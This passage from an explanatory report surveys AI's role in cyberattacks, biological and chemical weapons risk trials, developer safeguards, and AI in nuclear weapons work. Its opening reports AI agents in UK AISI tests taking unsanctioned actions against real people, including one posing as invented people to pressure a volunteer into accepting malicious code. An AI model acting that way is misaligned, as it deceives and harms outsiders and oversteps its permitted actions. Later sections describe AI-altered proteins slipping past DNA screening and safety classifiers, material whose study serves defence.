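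UK AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given its models internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those runs used Mythos 5, which took 17 of the actions, and the other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 was used in 43 runs overall, so it took unsanctioned actions in about one in five. In the most serious case, an agent posed as several invented people to press a volunteer to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Some of the agents had been wrongly led to think that the task had no permitted solution, but others took unsanctioned actions even when they had the instructions they needed.

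Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators asked whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. That explanation fits AISI's case poorly, because the institute has no model to sell. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, warns against treating the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents as one event, because each had a different cause and needs a different remedy. None of them occurred in ordinary commercial use.

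### Governments' own use

If Anthropic's attributions are right, China and Russia have used American AI for espionage. Much less is public about American operations, partly because developers can't see how agencies use their models on classified networks, and so can't report it.

US Cyber Command defends the Pentagon's networks and attacks foreign ones. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023, Congress told it to work with the Pentagon's chief information officer on a five-year plan for adopting AI in cyber operations. There is little other evidence of AI in military cyber operations. Anthropic's military usage policy permits offensive cyber operations, there are reports of Mythos at the National Security Agency, which works closely with Cyber Command, and the Chinese army has requested a network on which to practise AI-assisted attacks.

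The public record covers only plans, permissions and purchases. It doesn't show whether Cyber Command has used a frontier model against a foreign network, how much of any such attack a person had to approve, or whether it worked. Secrecy is normal because a government that describes a successful intrusion helps the target find it, but it also prevents outsiders from comparing American use with Chinese or Russian use.

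### The race to fix a flaw

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on timing. After someone finds a flaw, the software's developer writes and publishes a fix, and each owner installs it. Once the developer publishes the fix, an attacker has until the owner installs it to produce a working exploit.

Suppose that attackers need 20 days to turn a published fix into an exploit, and that an owner takes 30 days to install it:

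1. The owner is exposed for 30 − 20 = 10 days.
2. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the exposure grows to 30 − 1 = 29 days.
3. To get back to 10 days, the owner would have to install the fix within 11 days.

(The numbers are invented.) This calculation starts on the day the fix is published, so AI that helps the developer write the fix faster doesn't change it. For many organisations, installing the fix is the slow part. A hospital has to test an update first because it could stop a ward's equipment, and some old devices never receive updates. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment suggests that attackers already need much less time than before.

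Defenders gain most from AI that finds flaws early, before anyone has published them. An attacker who finds such a flaw first can use it until the developer discovers it, which may take years, but a developer with a good model may find it sooner. The developer can also search new code before release, when no customer is exposed. Attackers gain most from flaws that are already public but still unrepaired.

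### Why attackers may be ahead for now

*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, published in June 2026 by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concludes that AI will probably favour attackers in the near term. Much as in the race described above, AI can compress an attacker's work into fewer and quicker steps, but defenders have to check alerts, coordinate teams and repair systems that other people depend on. It predicts a period of higher risk while defenders catch up.

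The paper's long-term outlook is more hopeful. Many organisations now check their security periodically. With AI, they could continuously search for flaws, repair them and watch for intruders, using an up-to-date picture of the whole network. Because owners can see all of their own systems and intruders can't, this may give defenders an advantage that attackers would struggle to copy. Paul England, a co-author, told Galvin (2026), in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, that the main task is to shorten the interval between the near-term and long-term periods. Restricting the best models may give defenders more time, but England and his co-authors don't expect this to last as open-weight models spread.

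The forecast is expert judgement. The National Academies note that no widely accepted method exists for measuring how well AI attacks or defends, and they don't say when they expect the balance to shift. The incidents of 2026 fit the near-term part of the forecast, but no comparable evidence yet supports the long-term part, which depends on investment that many organisations have not yet made.

CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) gives other reasons to worry. One is the cost of running the best models. To use invented figures again, if it costs $1,000 to search one system thoroughly, a company with 5,000 systems would pay $5 million to search them all, while an attacker could try 20 of them for $20,000 and needs only one to be weak. The argument is weaker for widely used software, where one developer can pay for the search and protect every customer with the same fix. CNAS also expects attackers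 to tolerate unreliable AI better than defenders can. An attacker may not care if an agent crashes a stranger's server, but a defender whose agent shuts down the payroll system has caused the kind of damage the agent was meant to prevent.

Attackers need to succeed only once to get in, but they then have to avoid detection for as long as the operation lasts. The traces that Google found suggest that automated tools are still bad at this. Stealth matters much less to a thief who can leave with the data in six hours than to a spy who wants to stay for years.

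### The lesson of Ukraine

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many experts expected a huge cyber offensive to play a decisive part, but it was fairly modest. CNAS attributes this to the labour involved, since a sophisticated attack can take months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which makes it hard to synchronise with a moving army. AI that ran whole operations at machine speed could remove that limit. It could also leave leaders less time to stop an exchange of attacks from escalating.

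CNAS's forecast is open to doubt even if its history is right, because labour may not have been the main limit on cyber operations. On the first day of the invasion, Russian hackers disrupted a satellite network that Ukraine's forces used, but Ukraine went on fighting. Engineers can often restart a computer system within days, while a power station hit by a missile may take months to rebuild. If labour was not the main limit, cheaper cyberattacks would cause more disruption without deciding many battles.

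In September 2025, CNAS judged that AI had only "nascent" ability to run complex operations by itself, but later cases have made that description outdated. Those cases don't settle the military question, because almost all of them involved stealing information. Stolen information can still matter in war, and the drone software that the Russian group took may be more useful to an army than cutting off power for a day.

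### Evidence that would settle it

The number of AI-assisted attacks will be a poor measure of how much harm AI adds. As hackers adopt AI for everyday work, nearly every attack will soon count as AI-assisted, even if the total number of attacks doesn't rise. Total losses are a better measure, but they also rise when more of the economy goes online.

The argument that AI favours attackers would be stronger if the time between a fix's release and the first attack on the flaw kept falling faster than the time owners take to install the fix. Repeated breaches of organisations that install fixes promptly and monitor their networks well would be even stronger evidence, because many victims in the public cases were weakly protected. The test of the military argument is whether a cyberattack disables something important for weeks while troops take advantage of the disruption.

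Defenders could point to a growing share of serious flaws that developers find before anyone exploits them, and to fewer successful breaches per attempt. Measuring both would require organisations to report failed attacks as well as successful ones, and how long each intruder stayed. CISA, which handles incidents across the federal government, could publish some of these figures without naming victims.

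## What studies show about AI and biological or chemical weapons

A hacker can carry out an attack entirely from a computer, but someone who wants to use a biological or chemical weapon also has to make a physical substance and release it. This makes it harder to use a model's test scores to estimate risk.

### The steps between a model and a weapon

To carry out a biological or chemical attack, a person or group must want to cause mass harm, know what to make and how, obtain materials and equipment, master the laboratory work, produce enough, and deliver it to the victims. The attack fails if any of these steps fails. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) maps general-purpose models onto some of the steps and specialised biological tools onto others.

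Chat models can most obviously help with knowledge, because they collect scattered published information, explain it and answer follow-up questions. They may also help with planning and with laboratory skill, by suggesting why an experiment failed. They can't supply controlled materials. They probably have little effect on intent, although someone who had dismissed an attack as impossible might reconsider.

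A calculation with invented numbers shows why researchers argue so much about laboratory skill. Suppose that a determined attacker has a 50% chance of acquiring the knowledge, then a 20% chance of getting the materials, 10% of mastering the laboratory work, 20% of producing enough and 20% of delivering it:

- The chance of completing every step is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500.
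- If AI makes the knowledge certain, the chance doubles to 1 in 1,250.
- If AI instead raises success in the laboratory from 10% to 50%, the chance rises fivefold, to 1 in 500.

Help with knowledge can't do more than double the risk in this example, because half of the attackers would have found the knowledge anyway.

### Models that advise and models that design

Chat models such as Claude and ChatGPT advise people in ordinary language. Biological design tools, trained on data such as gene and protein sequences, produce new designs or predict what a molecule will do. A chat model might help a beginner understand a published method, while a design tool is more useful to a specialist who wants something that doesn't exist in nature.

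Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have used a biological AI model to design a heavily modified virus from scratch, one that infects bacteria, not people. Many AI designs fail when someone makes them, so laboratory work is still necessary, but testing a batch of computer designs is much quicker than inventing them by hand.

*AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, described the period as one of refinement, without fundamental shifts. New evaluations showed that biological AI models still do badly on cases unlike their training data, especially when predicting how mutations affect viruses. This seriously limits their usefulness to anyone trying to design a new pathogen.

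Safeguards are much weaker on design tools than on chat models. One survey that Bengio and colleagues cite found that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. Another rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Restricting design tools would hinder a lot of medical research.

A chat model can now operate a design tool for a user who doesn't know how to use one. There is little research on how much this helps beginners.

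### The trials of 2024

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon. Even studying the question too closely could breach national security law or the treaties that ban these weapons. Researchers instead ask people to write plans or do harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills.

Two early trials assessed written plans. In a RAND study of 36 people, some teams planned a biological attack using only the internet, while others also used a chat model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in quality, though the participants used public versions of the models that often refused to help. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the average score was 0.88 points higher for biologists with GPT-4 and 0.25 points higher for students with it, but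 neither difference was statistically significant.

These trials now matter mainly as history, because current models are far more capable. But OpenAI's result raised the still unanswered question of whether AI helps experts more than beginners.

### Better than experts on paper

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, has 279 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Specialists wrote and reviewed the questions, many of which include images. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even though each expert answered questions in their own specialty.

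The result shows that a model can supply advice that people usually learn through experience. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. On a similar test about human pathogens in the same report, every model beat the expert reference score while answering only 48.3% to 61% of the questions correctly.

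Models also do less well on longer tasks. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that UK AISI found models performed better on biology questions but still struggled to complete a genetic design task from start to finish.

AI models can help beginners solve written biology problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score, but the models did better still alone. The novices sometimes made the answers worse, perhaps because they couldn't tell which advice to trust.

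### The trial behind Anthropic's stricter safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. The company had asked participants to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Some used only the internet, while others also used Claude without its usual safeguards. The group with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as the internet-only group. Bengio and colleagues call this substantial assistance but say larger studies need to confirm such results.

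A better plan can still fail. Anthropic took precautions with Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its danger threshold, though it didn't claim that the model had. OpenAI and Google took similar precautions in 2025. This reversed the burden of proof, because the companies had previously added such measures only if tests showed a danger.

### Novices in a real laboratory

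Laboratory trials test more realistically whether AI helps people do biological work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where staff with no laboratory experience tried a routine procedure on bacteria with or without an AI model. The results slightly favoured the group with AI, but with only ten participants they prove little.

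*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Of 153 people with little laboratory experience, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet alone, and 77 to use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Over eight weeks, each person had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that stand in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory, with safety training but no scientific instruction. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

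The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but excluding those who left can make the groups less comparable. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced success, to 2.62.

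Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense because beginners need to see this kind of work done. The AI users lost confidence in the models as the weeks passed, while the internet users became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

In its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the non-profit Active Site calls its trial the largest and longest of its kind. The trial still covered only some of the steps needed to make a biological weapon. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project.

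### How large an effect the trial could have missed

"No significant difference" is easy to misread as "no effect". The trial's own numbers show how much help it could have overlooked:

1. In the internet group, 5 of 76 people completed the core tasks, or 6.6%.
2. By the researchers' statistical test, with the usual 5% threshold, the AI group would have needed at least 13 successes among its 77 members, or 17%, for the difference to count as significant.
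3. Suppose that AI really doubles the success rate, to 13.2%. The AI group would then have about 0.132 × 77 = 10 successes on average, which is too few.

A trial of this size would therefore usually miss a true doubling. Hong and colleagues similarly calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%. The chance was 73% if AI tripled the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17.4%.

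The problem was the low success rate. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of participants to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Forecasters also overestimated success. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 experts in biosecurity or virology and 30 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction. The forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

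The trial is still good evidence against a very large effect. Its 95% confidence interval for the core tasks runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.62 times it, which is hard to reconcile with a fourfold improvement like the one on written problems. A member of the trial team wrote in an essay for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, that the result had led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

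Small effects may matter too. If AI raised the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, about seven more of every hundred people who tried would succeed. Whether that is alarming depends on how many people would try, which a laboratory trial can't measure.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

A reanalysis published in November 2026 gives an explanation for the trial's result other than tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and find hard to write down. Many readers had taken the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on such knowledge. For the reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, to read participants' conversations with the models and compare them with laboratory notebooks.

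A later analysis looked at one of the core tasks, in which participants chose components and a method on a computer before starting the practical work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. Since only 12 of them finished the task, practical skill looked like the main obstacle. But many had requested both right and wrong components, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people had both the right components and the right method. Measured against those 29, the 12 successes give a success rate of 41%, compared with 21% for the original 56.

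The models had often given wrong advice at this stage, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models are also better at handling the badly worded questions that beginners tend to ask.

This weakens the claim that only a lack of practical skill held the novices back, but it doesn't establish that 2026 models would raise success rates in the laboratory. Even among people who used the right components and method, 59% failed, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full trial with current models.

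The main reason is time rather than cost. METR estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to some leading written tests, but it took four people more than a year. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR proposes a separate series of trials about every six months. That would work for closed models, whose safeguards a company can tighten later, but not for open-weight ones.

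### Experts and the models of 2026

Most beginners would need a lot of help to become dangerous, but an experienced biologist might need help with only one or two steps. Experts could therefore be the first people AI makes dangerous. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with experts. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success at original research is harder to define than success at a known procedure.

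Developers instead test experts on paper. Anthropic's April report on Claude Mythos Preview, *System Card* (2026), includes a virology trial with biologists. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary, plans made with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for plans made with the older Opus 4.6. That is a clear improvement, but a single critical failure may stop a plan from working.

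Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons:

- CB-1 means that a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
- CB-2 means that a model can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic finds it hard to tell whether its strongest models have reached CB-1, so it treats them as if they have, as a precaution. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 hadn't reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

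Three months later, Anthropic gave more detail about Mythos 5.1, which specialists had used to try to develop catastrophic scenarios. They rated its help from 0 to 4, where 3 means as useful as a knowledgeable specialist and 4 means comparable to a world-leading expert. The median score in biology was 2, for saving an expert meaningful time, and no specialist gave a 4. The specialists considered the scenarios largely feasible, but the model made basic errors of scale, presented guesses as figures, and understated practical obstacles until challenged. Users who knew the subject caught these mistakes more often than those who didn't.

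In a separate exercise, Anthropic asked five teams to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using AI. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the three with general microbiologists, but graders couldn't reliably tell their work apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view said the task would have been impossible without the model. The result suggests that AI can make up for some missing expertise in planning, but we can't tell how much because there were only five teams and none worked without AI.

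Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, did moderately better. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's estimate that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No team scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model hasn't reached CB-2 but objects that Anthropic doesn't say what score would change its mind.

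That criticism is fair, because the final decision rests on the judgement of a company that wants to sell the model. An outside review by MCNAIR notes that, now that CB-1 is assumed, Anthropic's assessments focus on whether models can replace or greatly speed up experts. That is the area with the least laboratory evidence.

### Developers' biological safeguards

The main safeguard on closed models is a classifier, a separate program that blocks dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic also pays people who report ways past its defences, watches for suspicious users, and protects the model's weights from theft. It sells the same underlying model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply to use the less restricted Mythos.

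Classifiers are likely to block many more legitimate requests than malicious ones, because malicious requests are so rare. In a hypothetical example, suppose 10 of every million biology requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would block 9 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Researchers whose work is repeatedly blocked may switch to a model with fewer safeguards.

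*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. The company still barred work that could serve both medicine and weapons, including virology and toxicology. In the example above, an 85% cut would reduce the wrongly blocked requests to about 1,500. The change may also have let through a larger number of dangerous requests, depending on which blocks Anthropic removed.

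Real cases are scarce, but Gounder (2026) writes in *Anthropic report* that in September Anthropic described five in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development. Such research often has a legitimate purpose too, so these cases were not necessarily weapons programmes. Because the users were scientists, the cases are another reason to study experts as well as beginners.

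Open-weight models are harder to protect. Developers can leave material about pathogens out of the training data, but Bengio and colleagues report that researchers haven't thoroughly tested many such measures and that users can undo them.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Many of these companies check each order against known dangerous sequences and question or refuse suspicious ones. This screening can keep an attacker from getting the materials, no matter how good the advice they received.

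One worry about AI design tools is that someone could use them to alter a dangerous protein so much that screening software wouldn't recognise it, even though the protein still worked. A team led by Microsoft researchers tested this and published the results in *Science* in October 2025. The software missed many AI-altered versions of proteins of concern. Before publishing, the researchers told the software's developers, who updated their products. The updated software caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

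The team judged the designs by computer and didn't make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed 3% would have been dangerous. The episode shows that developers can fix this kind of weakness when someone reports it privately, though they will probably need to do so again as design tools improve. Screening also doesn't help if an attacker can buy from a company that doesn't screen, and Gounder points to gaps in American DNA screening.

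### Much less evidence on chemical weapons

None of the trials with a comparison group tested chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues find that chemical risks have received less attention than biological ones, and developers withhold some of their results. Anthropic reports ratings of Mythos 5.1 from three chemistry specialists. Two considered the model as helpful as a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it zero. The panel is too small and divided for an average to mean much.

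In the best-known demonstration, researchers had a drug-discovery model design toxic molecules instead of medicines, and it generated 40,000 in six hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026). The researchers produced only computer designs, and an attacker would still need ingredients, equipment and a way to make the chemicals without being poisoned. Known chemical weapons are already deadly, so it is unclear how much an attacker would gain from a new one.

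The lack of research on AI and chemical weapons matters because a chemical attack may be easier to carry out than a biological one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s. Its attempts at biological weapons failed, but its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people. Researchers have probably concentrated on biology because chemical weapons don't spread from person to person, so their worst cases are smaller than those of a pandemic.

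### Does lack of skill still protect people?

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle, because an attacker still has to obtain equipment and controlled materials and carry out delicate work that even professionals often get wrong. Aum Shinrikyo's failures fit this view, as does the laboratory trial, in which about 94% of novices failed to complete the core tasks despite having a free laboratory and eight weeks to practise. Few groups combine the skill, resources and wish to kill at random, and those with the skill may not need a chatbot's help.

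In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that the term covers very different abilities, from basic techniques that a beginner can learn in days or weeks to diagnosing unfamiliar failures, which an expert may need years to learn. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills, which American universities teach widely. In 2022, those universities awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields. Jia and colleagues work at SecureBio, which aims to reduce these risks.

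The trial supports part of each argument. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or an AI model, far more than the researchers had expected. But very few people in either group could do all the core tasks. Individual techniques seem easier to learn than sceptics suggest, but completing a series of them remains hard.

The large number of trained biologists is also a problem for Jia and colleagues' argument. If so many people already have the basic skills but attacks are still extremely rare, something else must be preventing attacks, most likely a lack of intent or the difficulty of the other steps. AI that teaches laboratory skills would then add less to the risk. Jia and colleagues could reply that most of the few people who intend an attack lack the training, and that these are the people AI might help.

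The trial's age strengthens the case for concern. The novices used models from mid-2025, and companies have released several generations since, so the results are no reason to be reassured about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues also warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate. Sceptics can fairly respond that better models won't remove the need for materials and practice, and that predictions of large uplift have been wrong before.

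The possible scale of the harm also affects how much proof a government should want before acting. Suppose, as an invented example, that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, and AI that doubled the chance would add another 100. A trial of 153 people could not detect such a small change in the yearly chance of an attack. But the same calculation can justify almost any precaution if someone assumes a large enough disaster, so it is only as reliable as the estimate of how likely the attack is, which is mostly guesswork.

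## AI in nuclear and conventional weapons programmes

Several governments build nuclear and conventional weapons openly, and some now use AI in that work. Programmes to make biological and chemical weapons have to stay secret because treaties ban those weapons.

Using AI to design and produce weapons is different from building autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. An engineer may use AI to find a lighter casing for a missile that a person aims, and an autonomous drone may be designed without any AI tools. Autonomous weapons get most of the public attention, but design and production could matter as much in a long war because they affect how quickly a country can replace the weapons it uses.

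### Warheads without test explosions

The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992. It still has to know whether its warheads would work and are safe to store. Many of them are decades old, and their plutonium and other materials change with age.

The nuclear laboratories answer these questions mostly by calculation. They measure how parts have aged, run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and put the results into simulations, which they compare with records of the old tests. The calculations are enormous because a warhead's materials change within tiny fractions of a second under extreme conditions. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists nuclear reactions, the decay of materials and the effects of weapons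 among the things the laboratories' supercomputers can model.

AI can speed up the simulations by approximating their results. Suppose, for illustration, that a full simulation takes a week and a laboratory has a thousand finished ones on file. The laboratory can train a small AI model on them to predict the result from the starting conditions, use that model to check a hundred thousand variations in an afternoon, and run the full simulation only on the few that look worrying. But the model reproduces any mistakes in the original simulation, and it becomes unreliable when conditions differ much from those it was trained on. It also can't supply missing test data.

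General-purpose models help with more ordinary work. Simulation programs grow over decades, and a model can help a physicist change code written by a retired colleague. They can also search old records. According to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, some of the Energy Department's nuclear research survives only in handwritten notes, paper files or photographic film.

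### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on its Venado supercomputer, which it had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Researchers at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories also use the machine. All three laboratories work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear warheads. Los Alamos said the new work would include research on how plutonium ages and on protection against biological threats.

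Venado has 2,560 accelerators, about a sixteenth of what a 100-megawatt data centre could hold but more than enough to run a model. The announcement described o3 as OpenAI's latest reasoning model, although OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier, so the laboratories had the same lag behind public releases as other classified users.

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said at the launch that work which once took years "could happen in months". This was a supplier's forecast, and the laboratory gave no measurement of time saved. Alex Scheinker, a physicist who uses AI to run the particle accelerator at Los Alamos, is more restrained, calling it "just more math" in extracts that van der Weij posted from a reporter's visit to the laboratory. Another extract describes reviewing components of the nuclear deterrent for ways to make them cheaper, easier and safer to manufacture.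 Production may be the more important use, since a country that already has proven warhead designs gains little from new ones if its factories can't produce them fast enough.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department programme is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and experimental facilities into one AI platform for research, with help from universities and companies. Its director, Darío Gil, said in the department's launch statement that the programme would double the productivity of research and development.

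The department has published 26 challenges for the programme, and Scientific American counts seven that directly concern nuclear weapons and national security:

- detecting nuclear or radiological attacks and responding to them;
- tracing radioactive material to its source after an incident;
- spotting signs, in satellite images and other data, that someone is moving nuclear material illicitly;
- searching the archive of old weapons tests and experiments;
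- scheduling and steering new experiments automatically;
- planning safety at hazardous production sites, with less paperwork;
- improving the handover from the groups that design warheads to those that make them.

The first three are defensive. The last comes closest to weapons development, since its purpose is to get modernised warheads into production sooner. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* calls it "Integrating Design and Production Operations for Nuclear Deterrence". None of the seven would put AI in charge of a launch. Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar, told Scientific American that nobody in the US government wants that. He worries more about people who treat AI as an oracle, particularly when judging whether an attack is under way.

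In NSPM-11, the White House gave the programme a wider national-security role, telling the Energy Secretary to work with other agencies through Genesis on ways to apply AI to national security missions, including with private companies. Unlike most of the surrounding orders, this one has no deadline. The NNSA had already asked companies and universities how they could help it develop AI on classified systems, with replies due in January 2026. It wanted "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering". In July, ExchangeMonitor's *Gil* (2026) reported that the NNSA would use the shared Genesis computing for its own research challenges.

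The open funding is small for such a broad programme. In March 2026 the department invited bids for $293 million of projects across more than 20 of the challenges, according to Nuclear News' *DOE announces Genesis Mission request for applications* (2026). Spread evenly, that is less than $15 million per challenge, though weapons work probably has other funding. The White House compares Genesis to the Manhattan Project, but IFP, a think tank that favours faster scientific progress, objects that the Manhattan Project had one goal rather than 26. IFP wants clearer, numerical goals. Outsiders would also need these to check Gil's promise of doubled productivity.

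### What a new nuclear state lacks

The main obstacle for a government seeking its first nuclear weapon is getting fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enriching uranium takes a plant full of precise machines, and making plutonium takes a reactor and a second plant to process dangerously radioactive fuel. These facilities are expensive and take years to build. Other countries restrict sales of the equipment, and inspectors and spy satellites look for the buildings.

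Information has long been a lesser obstacle. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to weapons secrets to design a bomb from published sources. They produced a credible design within about three years. Libya bought weapon design documents from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but gave up its programme in 2003 without having made the material for a bomb.

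Suppose a state needs eight years to build its plants and produce enough fissile material, while its scientists spend three of those years designing the weapon. The programme would still take eight years if AI cut the design work to three months. AI would shorten the programme only if it helped with the plants, for example by diagnosing faults in machinery. That is possible, particularly for a state that already has competent engineers, but the published uplift trials concern biology and don't measure it. AI may also help inspectors, who can use it to search satellite images for construction they would otherwise miss.

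A terrorist group is even less likely to be able to build such plants, so it would have to steal or buy the material. Guarding and accounting for stored material therefore protect against a terrorist bomb much more than any limit on a chatbot does.

A state that already has fissile material could use AI to improve its weapons, but how far it can trust its simulations depends on the nuclear tests it can compare them with. North Korea has carried out six tests, compared with about 1,000 by the United States, so it has far less data for checking simulations.

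### A classifier for nuclear questions

Developers of chat models can't easily judge which nuclear questions are dangerous, because the answers are secret. In 2024 the NNSA started testing Claude in a secure setting, and it spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of the model. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written so that it could be shared with a private company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) dates the announcement of this work to 21 August 2025.

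The NNSA and Anthropic couldn't share their best evidence because they had to protect secrets and users' privacy, respectively. They instead tested the classifier on invented conversations, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It caught 94.8% of the worrying conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the conversations correctly.

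These figures also give a rough idea of what was in the test:

1. There were no false alarms, so every mistake was a worrying conversation that the classifier missed. It missed 5.2% of those, and its mistakes came to 3.8% of the whole test.
2. Worrying conversations therefore made up about 3.8 ÷ 5.2 = 73% of the test.
3. If the test had 300 conversations, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless conversations would still have a 5% chance of passing 80 of them without an error.

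So "zero false positives" is compatible with a false alarm rate of a few per cent. That rate would matter in normal use, where nearly all nuclear conversations are harmless. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real traffic, it wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. A second program, which analyses several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately worrying questions without knowing that it was switched on.

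Anthropic offered its classifier approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Developers of closed models could adopt it, but anyone running an open-weight model can leave the classifier out. Leaving it out does less damage than it would in biology, because someone trying to build a nuclear weapon would still need to obtain fissile material.

### Conventional weapons and the shortage of measurements

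Many countries make drones, shells and missiles, and AI could help at every stage of design and production, from shaping a wing to inspecting welds. Few measured savings have been published. Most figures come from manufacturers or design institutes describing their own work, usually without stating what they compared it with.

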